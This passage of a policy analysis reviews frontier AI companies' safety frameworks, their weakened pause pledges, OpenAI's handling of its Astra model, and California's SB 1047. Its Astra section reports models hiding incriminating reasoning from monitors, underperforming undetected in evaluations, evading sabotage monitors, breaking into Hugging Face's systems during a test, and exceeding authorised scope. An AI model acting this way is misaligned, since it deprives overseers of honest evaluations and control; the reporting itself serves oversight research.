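Of the six signatories that had not, IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing that METR counted. Inflection's failure to publish is the most understandable, since most of its staff had left for Microsoft two months before it signed.

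| | Original 16 signatories | All 20 signatories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Framework published soon after Paris | 10, including xAI's draft | 11 |
| Framework published by December 2025 | 10 | 12 |
| No framework by December 2025 | 6, including IBM and Samsung | 8 |

The only change was Nvidia, and by December 2025 xAI had replaced its draft with a final version. METR still listed 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu as having published nothing. The deadline evidently prompted several companies to write something in a hurry, and the rest faced little pressure after it passed.

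The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine leading developers and evidence up to 3 June 2026. Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework by then, almost 16 months after the deadline. Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, was the only company leader in the index to have signed an October 2025 public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. That ban is far more drastic than the stop in paragraph IV, yet his company has not written down the thresholds it promised in 2024.

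### Thresholds and promises to halt

A published framework may still lack thresholds or provisions for halting. In December 2025 METR updated its comparison to cover all 12 published frameworks and recorded which elements each contained. At about the same time, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same 12 documents for the nonprofit SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The table combines METR's findings on thresholds and halting with SaferAI's overall scores.

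| Company | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development | Overall score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18% |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | 18% |
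| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | 16% |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | 16% |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | 10% |
| Cohere | No | No | No | 8% |

Twenty companies signed a text that required them to set risk thresholds and promise not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Six of the 12 published policies have all three elements. This count is generous, because METR recorded only whether each element was present, and the wording varies a great deal.

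Microsoft's clause comes closest to paragraph IV. If the company identifies a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it "will pause development and deployment" until mitigation practices catch up. G42 promises to pause development of a model if it can't reach the necessary level of security, and Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches the company's critical threshold and mitigation fails. The version of Anthropic's policy in force at the time still provided for pausing training and, in the worst case, deleting a model's weights.

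OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development of a model that reaches the "Critical" level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. But the chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decisions and may accept any remaining risk, while an internal safety group only makes recommendations. Google DeepMind does not say it will stop. Its framework instead gives examples of conditions under which it will consider a risk acceptable, one of which is security that matches or exceeds what is applied to other models with similar capabilities. A company with poor security could meet that condition if its competitors' security were equally poor.

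Outside the six, Amazon promises not to deploy a model that exceeds its thresholds but makes no such promise about training. Nvidia mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" without saying when a pause would be necessary. Naver concedes that "in theory" there may be AI systems it should not deploy. Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation material and discriminatory outputs, and has no thresholds for catastrophic risks. This fits the position its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, took at Seoul, where he urged companies to concentrate on the risks most likely to cause problems, naming disinformation, data security and bias. Cohere also left out the risk of AI systems copying themselves, saying that research on it was too immature.

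Most of the thresholds are hard to test. Anthropic's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use them. OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. Each company decides how much help is significant or meaningful.

OpenAI uses a fixed baseline, measuring a model's help against the tools available in 2021. This is a good design. If evaluators compared each model with whatever was on the market, the baseline would rise with every release, and a model that would have caused alarm in 2023 could pass in 2026 because its predecessors were nearly as dangerous. Meta's critical threshold seems open to this problem. It applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and a model is arguably not unique if a rival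 with the same abilities is already on sale. In that case, Meta's definition would make its commitment depend on what competitors have released, although paragraph IV contains no such condition.

xAI and Magic rely more on numbers, as METR pointed out. xAI's standard for releasing a system is that it answers fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden questions about biology and chemistry, and that it is dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark for lying. Anyone with access to the questions could check this, but a model that lies 49 percent of the time would pass. Magic uses a score of 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a test of programming. When its models exceed that score, the company will halt further development unless it has adequate tests for dangerous capabilities. This is a sensible alarm for a small company, but the number only shows that the time has come to look for danger.

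Six frameworks have some kind of threshold and some condition for halting both development and deployment. In the clauses METR quotes, none of the 12 companies promised to stop training at a numerical threshold for danger.

The Future of Life Institute has since found that four of the six companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. The other two are G42 and Microsoft.

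### What the scores measure

Stelling and colleagues took their standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They used 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance, then two more checked the results for consistency. A criterion missing from a framework scored 0 percent, one partially addressed scored 25, and one addressed in an exemplary way scored 100. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider".

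The median score was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion from its competitors would score 54 percent. This second figure is more useful because a company can hardly claim that something is impossible when a rival has already put it in writing. A low score against nuclear standards is easier to dismiss as unfair to a young industry. The gap was largest in governance, where the median was 20 percent and copying the best practices would give 75 percent. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audits, and most scored zero on having an executive responsible for risk.

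No company reached 25 percent on defining how much risk it was willing to accept. Simeon Campos, who co-wrote the study, had made the same objection to Anthropic's policy in 2023, and the study used his own proposals as its benchmark, so it was bound to expose this weakness. The weakness is real, though, since two years later the thresholds still relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable".

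The study acknowledges most of its other limits. It graded documents, not behaviour, so a company with good practices and a thin document would score badly, and one that ignored an excellent document would score well. It also checked whether a process was present, not whether it was any good. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, so I trust G42's third place less than the other rankings.

The Future of Life Institute used a different method. Seven outside experts assessed 37 indicators in six areas, gave letter grades with whatever weighting they thought right, and the institute averaged them. For safety frameworks the grades were:

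- Anthropic: B-
- OpenAI: C+
- Google DeepMind: C
- Meta: C-
- xAI: D
- Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud: D-
- DeepSeek and Mistral: F

Both assessments rate Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents highest, but neither rates any company's document as good. The assessments are not independent, because the institute took its indicators for this area from SaferAI and drew on its evidence, though the institute's own panel did the grading. The institute also campaigns for stricter rules, so it might be expected to grade harshly. The assessments differ slightly on Google DeepMind and Meta. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead because Meta's framework has more explicit commitments and threat scenarios, while Google DeepMind's relies more on wording that lets the company decide later.

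Among the companies with the lowest grades, Z.ai and Alibaba have no frameworks, but reviewers gave them a little credit for having dedicated safety teams. Companies without frameworks also got some credit for signing safety commitments, though one reviewer dismissed those signatures as "generic and used only as a reference". Alibaba never signed at Seoul but got a better grade than Mistral, which did.

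Like SaferAI, the panel mainly complained that thresholds were rarely quantitative, independent oversight was weak, and it was often unclear who could order a halt. The reviewers noted that Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment decisions, and that xAI's framework names no one with authority to decide, which made its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

### The complaint about Google

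In the best-known attempt to hold a signatory to the Seoul commitments, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter in August 2025 accusing Google DeepMind of breaking them. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and safety tests. It published a short one some weeks later and a fuller account after that. Google had called the March release experimental, and it responded to the letter by saying that it was keeping its commitments.

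The parliamentarians had a good case that Google had broken the spirit of the commitments. Companies had agreed to report publicly on what their models could do and to explain how outsiders had helped test them, and this information is most useful when people start using a model. The case that Google had broken the letter of the text was weaker, because no paragraph sets a deadline for reports on individual models, so Google could argue that a late report still met the commitment. Calling the model "experimental" was a less convincing defence, since paragraph I requires a risk assessment before deployment and the public could already use the model.

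The complaint was about disclosure. Nobody alleged that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed a threshold Google could not mitigate, but outsiders need the disclosure to know whether it had. Google was not alone. Stelling and colleagues noted that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although its own framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results.

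## How companies changed and tested their promises to stop, 2025–2026

The Future of Life Institute found that four developers had weakened or voided their pledges to pause. Three of them, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025 and Anthropic in February 2026, did so by adding terms that let them cite competitors' conduct as a reason to continue after a model reached a dangerous capability. All three kept a list of dangerous capabilities to watch for. Six months after Anthropic's change, OpenAI reported that a new model might have reached the highest level in its framework, the level at which it had promised to halt.

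### OpenAI makes room for a careless rival

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated models on four levels, from Low to Critical. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, dropped Low and Medium, which OpenAI said had played no practical part in its work, and kept High and Critical. A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

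OpenAI kept its promise to stop in this revision. It tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. In each, it promises to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. A company can specify a safeguard well before the safeguard works, but other passages mostly address this by requiring protection that is adequate in practice.

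Under a short new passage headed "Marginal risk", OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI reasons that a reckless release raises the danger to everyone and limits how much its own precautions can achieve.

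Suppose safeguards were scored out of ten, and OpenAI required an eight for a model that could help novices make a pathogen. If a rival released an equally capable model with safeguards that scored three, OpenAI could lower its requirement to four. If the next company's safeguards scored one, OpenAI could lower it to two. The conditions slow this decline and make it public, but the least careful company still determines how low OpenAI can go. The condition about overall risk also becomes easier to meet as a rival's safeguards get weaker, because OpenAI's model adds less risk when a dangerous model is already available.

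A competitor's carelessness could also affect OpenAI's decisions without OpenAI invoking the clause. When OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models. OpenAI did not require an announcement or set a minimum standard for that step.

Fortune (2025) reported that the line about rivals drew criticism, as did OpenAI's decision to make testing for disinformation voluntary. OpenAI had stressed the conditions in its announcement, but they depend on outsiders being able to tell what the original standard was. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new text, called the High standard "super vague" and found it very unclear what level of assurance would be enough. If outsiders can't tell what the standard requires, they won't notice when it is lowered slightly.

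### Google DeepMind's dependence on the field

Under Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, the company would put deployment or development on hold, or add other protocols such as more precise tests, if a model set off an early warning before mitigations were ready. This was already weaker than Anthropic's promise, because the company could add protocols without stopping.

In the February 2025 revision of its framework, Google DeepMind argued that some mitigations do society little good unless every company with comparable models applies them. It presented these mitigations as recommendations to the whole industry and said that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it did not set out steps for confirming what a rival had done or for announcing a change. A further revision that September added new risks,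 including harmful manipulation, and extended safety reviews to some large internal uses of its models, but the promise to hold back a model stayed conditional.

The argument is strongest for theft, because better security at Google does little to protect the world if a hostile state can steal an equally capable model from a less secure company. It is weaker for a model that might act against its developer's wishes, because each company that contains its own model removes one source of danger, whatever the others do.

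### Anthropic gives up the unilateral promise

Anthropic made the largest change, because it had made the clearest promise. It had also been the first company to publish such a framework, and 11 others followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance think tank GovAI. The second version, published in October 2024, loosened the procedures around the promise to pause. Anthropic turned its threshold for models acting alone, the only one with a numerical warning level, into a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing, and it lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to as much as six. Anthropic said that version still kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

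Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it will do itself from what it recommends to the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry can go much further than its own commitments. If a model could help a moderately resourced team with expert backing build a weapon far deadlier than any past pandemic, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that such teams will not become significantly more likely to cause that harm. This would probably require security at about the fourth of the five levels on a scale devised by the RAND Corporation. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as its current ones, applied to more uses, and policy advice to governments. In 2023, it had said it would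 not train a model until it had the security that the model's level called for.

| Company | Earlier promise | Revised promise | Role of rivals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Develop a model only if it rates high or below after safeguards | "halt further development" at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards | May lower its requirements, but must stay above the rival |
| Google DeepMind | Put a model on hold, or add other protocols, if mitigations are not ready | Similar, with some mitigations recast as advice to the industry | Adoption may depend on what others adopt |
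| Anthropic | Do not train or deploy without adequate safeguards | Delay only in stated competitive situations | Decides whether a promise to delay applies at all |

An appendix lists two situations in which Anthropic would still delay. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic currently defines as those able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.

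- Anthropic is ahead. It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to have one. It will delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- Every competitor is careful. Anthropic has strong evidence that all the companies with such models can make a strong case that they have contained the risk. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

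If Anthropic and two rivals all had highly capable models, and one rival had excellent safeguards while the other had almost none, neither promise to delay would apply. Anthropic would have no lead, and not all of its competitors would be careful. A close race with at least one reckless developer is likely, and it is also the situation in which stopping would be hardest and perhaps most useful. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. Both promises require positive evidence, so Anthropic can continue when it is uncertain. Neither promise covers a model that could help with biological weapons but could not speed up research. A third commitment in the appendix does cover such a model. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily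 delay anything.

Anthropic described a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer stopped to add safeguards while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this had not yet happened. It also said it could no longer specify in advance which tests or controls future models would need, and called fixed lists of controls "overly rigid".

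In exchange, outsiders get more information. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and promises to disclose when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are equally risky. If comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Outside review is required only when a report covers highly capable models and omits information that a safety researcher would need. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. These changes improve oversight, but no reviewer can order a halt. Anthropic says the public goals in its new safety roadmaps are "not hard commitments". Version 3.4 of the policy, issued in July, still has the appendix on competitors.

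### The replies

Transformer, which covers AI policy, headlined its February article "The end of voluntary pauses". The headline was fair about the unconditional promise but too strong as a forecast, since OpenAI voluntarily paused some of its work within six months.

Other critics returned to the dispute over what Anthropic had promised in 2023. They argued that if Anthropic had always meant to stop only when others did, it could have written that, and that the move from an unconditional promise to a conditional one was enormous. Anthropic's own account supports them, since the company writes that its previous policy committed it to bring risk down to acceptable levels "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

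Anthropic is right that one company's pause would not stop the others, and that a stop lasting years could hand the lead to someone worse. But it had considered this argument in 2023 and rejected it in a footnote. Since then, the situation it feared had not come about, while highly capable models had come closer, so the promise had become harder to keep.

The argument also weakens as more companies adopt it. By February 2026 the promises of three leading developers depended partly on one another's conduct, and none of the three could reliably inspect the others' safeguards. In 2023 Simeon Campos had suggested a reciprocal promise with enforcement and approval under competition law, but the companies made their promises reciprocal without including enforcement.

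The British and South Korean governments, which brokered the Seoul commitments, do not appear to have objected publicly to any of these revisions. They had little basis to object, because the text they negotiated allows a company to change its approach if it publishes its reasons, as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all did. But paragraph IV, the promise to stop, makes no exception for what rivals do. If Anthropic continued development in a close race without adequate mitigations, it would comply with its own policy but violate the plain meaning of the commitment it signed in Seoul.

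### Astra approaches the Critical level

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development that it later released as GPT-6 Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company tightened isolation and network controls, began monitoring all uses in which Astra could take actions, and paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI presented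 the slowdown as required by its framework. A White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration.

The finding itself looks sound. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that this score may be inflated, because in one task the model failed with the flaw it had been given and used a different one it recalled from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. On that test, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

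The table sets OpenAI's steps against the framework of April 2025, which was still in force.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What the framework required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out Critical; paused Astra work that missed the new security requirements | Begin work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold; add protection during development if it is forecast to reach Critical |
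| 18 August | Kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold and many Astra workloads paused; let compliant Astra training continue | The same, since OpenAI had not declared the level reached |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run under new requirements | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise risk during development |
| 1 September | Declared Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient for release | Halt development until it had specified Critical-level safeguards |
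| 3 September | Released Astra with its strongest cyber functions restricted; published the system card | Sufficient safeguards before release; a public account of tests and reasoning |

Every step OpenAI took has a counterpart in its framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the new monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored, and that the security changes had delayed frontier research. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber risk. OpenAI never invoked its clause on rivals, which would have required a public announcement. It later complained, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026),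 that pausing had hurt it competitively while it had no way of knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

### When the halt clause should have applied

OpenAI never halted Astra's development as a whole. Its defence rests on the wording of its framework, which calls for a halt when a model has reached Critical. In August the company had said only that it could not rule that level out. For a model forecast to reach Critical, the framework calls for additional safeguards, which OpenAI was adding. On 1 September, 25 days after the first warning, OpenAI announced both that Astra had reached Critical, which triggered the duty to halt, and that no halt was needed. By then it had written the new requirements, restarted its biggest run and judged the model safe to release.

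Companies had previously read "cannot rule out" more strictly. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for biological and chemical weapons. In February 2026 OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. If it had also treated Astra as Critical as a precaution on 7 August, it would have had to stop all further development until it had specified a Critical standard, which the 2025 document had left for later. Instead, OpenAI stopped the workloads that failed its new requirements while it was still working those requirements out.

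The opposite reading has some merit. A total halt would also have stopped the safety and alignment experiments that OpenAI moved first to its new, more secure systems. A company that wanted to dodge its promise could also have kept quiet until September.

OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, though it did not promise to. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was still rewriting the document on 18 August 2026. Two weeks later it applied the 2025 definition word for word. OpenAI therefore judged its first Critical model by a framework it already considered inadequate, with extra rules it had drawn up during the month.

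Outsiders can only partly tell how much of the slowdown the threshold caused. In July, a different set of OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. In August, OpenAI cited both that incident and the Astra finding as reasons for its two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward a model for good results. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) links the two-week pause to the incident. The clearest response to the threshold was the pause in Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements, and that pause was partial from the start. On the six-step scale, OpenAI "acted on" its conditional commitment.

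By 10 August, Axios was reporting that OpenAI would eventually release Astra, although the safeguards were unfinished and OpenAI had not yet declared the level. From early on, the company seems to have used the threshold to decide when and how to release the model, and hardly at all to decide whether to release it.

### Who decided that the safeguards were enough

OpenAI made that decision itself, overseen by a board committee. There was also some doubt about whether the team that does the assessing still existed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, a few weeks before the Astra finding (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

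The company's evidence covered several safeguards. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, against 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, with decoy targets planted around a very hard task, Sol went for the decoys 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also limited what the public could use. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the standard version refuses advanced work such as writing proof-of-concept attacks, and that only a group of testers initially had access for advanced security tasks. This restriction probably did the most to reduce the danger from customers, since refusing an entire category of work is easier to enforce than judging each request.

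It does much less about the danger from the model itself. The system card reports that Astra was more able than Sol to control the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra could underperform in evaluations undetected when testers told it to, and it sometimes got past the monitors when they asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI said that in most of these cases it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security rules less often than Sol overall. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. Monitoring was one of the main safeguards OpenAI had relied on in August, so informed people could disagree about whether it had met the "sufficiently minimize" standard.

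Undetected underperformance also matters when a model appears not to have reached a threshold. In biology, OpenAI used four tests as preliminary indicators of the Critical level, and Astra fell short on all of them.

| What the model had to predict | Indicative threshold | Astra's best score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which variants of a virus shell would package correctly | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How mutations change the function of a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
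| Which bat coronaviruses enter which animals' cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| How a virus that infects bacteria would evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

These thresholds are a step forward because they are more precise than anything in the framework. OpenAI set them through internal discussion and expert advice, including a survey of 14 outside experts for three of the tests, and expects to change them. The halt clause would also apply here at the Critical level. On the first test, about 0.07 points separate continuing from halting, on a scale whose cut-off OpenAI chose, and the final decision is subject to a "holistic judgment". The model's shortfall is reassuring only if it was trying to score well. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model underperformed deliberately, but had shown that it might not be able to detect this.

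### Has a threshold ever stopped a model?

No developer has announced that it abandoned a model because the model crossed a capability threshold. Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's first High-level cyber model both went on sale with stronger safeguards. Astra came out 27 days after the first warning. Midway through that period, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. This reasoning followed its new policy, which relies on an argument about safety instead of a rule about stopping. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were outstripping safety and alignment.

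OpenAI came closest to a full stop in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorised. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, listed Astra among the models the company was holding back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. That describes a delay with no end date. OpenAI also halted training of its most capable models for 11 days after a security incident in September, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported, but no threshold had triggered the halt.

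In 2026, a finding about dangerous ability led to a release with restrictions, while a finding about behaviour kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market. The frameworks' thresholds measure what a model can do, not what it does, and Evan Hubinger had based his 2023 case for conditional pauses on that difference. His plan foresaw safety tests becoming the binding constraint, but it expected companies to write that condition down in advance. OpenAI's 2025 framework listed staying within instructions as one of several possible safeguards and set no passing mark for it.

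By November, OpenAI required a review and a "safety case", an argument that a model is safe enough, before the model could move from research to internal use and again before public release. It said these determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, which under the 2025 framework had been responsible for assessing whether safeguards were sufficient.

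## Attempts to write conditional stops into law

Under a voluntary safety framework, the company decides whether its model has crossed the threshold, and it can change the threshold later. A law could remove both powers. Three months after the Seoul summit, California's legislature passed a bill that would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Four Seoul signatories opposed the bill, a fifth gave it lukewarm support, and the owner of a sixth backed it. The governor vetoed it. American states have since passed weaker laws. The European Union went further, and most of the leading developers signed up to its rules.

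### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. An early version would have required developers to make a "positive safety determination" about a model before they began training it. This requirement resembled Andrea Miotti's 2023 proposal. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, and its allies opposed the early version in a letter of 8 May, arguing that frontier AI was a matter for the federal government. Wiener dropped the requirement as the bill moved through the legislature.

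AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces a later version of the bill, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and expensive modifications of such models. The bill sought to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere.

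Before starting to train such a model, a developer had to:

- protect it against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers;
- be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly;
- write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed it, including the conditions for a full shutdown;
- publish the protocol, with redactions, and send a copy to the state's attorney general.

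A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training and every copy under the developer's control. The bill required companies to be able to do this and to say when they would, but each company chose the conditions. A developer that had published its weights did not have to recall copies other people had downloaded, which answered part of the objection from Meta and other open-source developers.

SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. If a company found during a training run that its model could guide novices through making a nerve agent, and it had no working safeguard, it could have finished the run but could not have sold the model or let its own engineers write code with it. Paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments also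 covers development, so the voluntary promise was stricter than the bill on training.

SB 1047 provided for much stronger outside oversight. From 2026, developers would have needed a yearly independent audit. The attorney general could sue and seek an injunction, which could stop a release before any harm occurred. For a violation that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. If that computing power cost $300 million, the maximum penalties would be $30 million and then $90 million.

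One provision might have weakened this in practice. In deciding whether a company had taken reasonable care, a court could consider how its protocol compared with those of developers with similar models. If every protocol in the industry were poor, a poor one would look normal. But the comparison was not conclusive, so a court could still find that the whole industry had been careless.

The bill also took up an idea from the Future of Life Institute's April 2023 brief. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut off their access. The lack of such controls had been a main objection to the proposed 2023 pause.

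### Where the Seoul signatories stood

The companies attacked the bill for different reasons. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes a letter from Rob Sherman, a Meta policy executive, who accused Wiener of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". A few weeks earlier in Seoul, Meta had promised to help create such standards by setting its own thresholds. Sherman also made the more specific complaint that the obligations on open-source providers were unrealistic.

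Google warned that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Microsoft also wrote in opposition. More than 130 startup founders signed a letter from the incubator Y Combinator claiming that the bill could "kill California tech", although the bill's cost threshold exempted nearly all startups.

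OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on 21 August that rules on frontier models should be left to the federal government because of the models' importance to national security and competition with China. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued against the binding bill by citing voluntary promises, the White House commitments and the Seoul Declaration, as signs that Washington was already dealing with the problem. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). He was nearly right. OpenAI did object to giving state agencies responsibility for weapons risks, but it never explained why the duty to hold back an unsafe model was wrong in itself.

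Anthropic had offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it, and he adopted many of its amendments. The amendments removed a planned state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred. Anthropic (2024) then told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It liked that the bill required companies to adopt a safety protocol and be truthful about it, because at the time nothing prevented them from misleading the public. It also liked that the bill tied a company's liability for disasters to the quality of its protocol. But it still worried that the attorney general could seek injunctions before any harm had occurred, which was the part of the bill that most resembled a government-ordered stop. Anthropic called this power "a vector for overreach".

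Of the people running companies that signed the Seoul commitments, Elon Musk endorsed SB 1047 most clearly. He wrote on X on 26 August that it was a tough call but that California should probably pass the bill. xAI had less to lose than OpenAI, which Musk was suing at the time, but it was building models large enough to fall under the bill. His support therefore carries more weight than his signature on the pause letter. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, ran a group that co-sponsored the bill, so he at least had meant what he said at Seoul about laying the groundwork for domestic regulation.

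Supporters of SB 1047 argued that voluntary promises would not last. Wiener told legislators that nobody knew who would run the AI companies in five years or what profit pressures they would face. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who later helped found the AI Futures Project, told The Markup that OpenAI should not be trusted to follow its own procedures when a lot of money was at stake. He alleged that in 2022 Microsoft had given an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without the required approval. A better example came in February 2026, when Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to stop, even though the chief executive who had made the promise was still in charge.

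### Newsom's veto

Both houses of the legislature passed the bill by comfortable margins at the end of August. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, though in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe and that safety protocols "must be adopted". He also thought that state rules might be justified if Congress failed to act.

His main objection was that a bill covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

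These are reasonable points about which models a law should cover, but they are weaker as objections to the stop. SB 1047 used size only to decide which companies had duties, and barred release based on whether there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company with a large but harmless model could have released it after completing a protocol and an audit. The bill also required a state agency to update the computing threshold every year from 2027.

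The threshold does not seem to have been Newsom's deciding objection. The law he signed a year later uses the same figure of 10^26 operations but leaves out the bar on release, the audits and the shutdown requirement.

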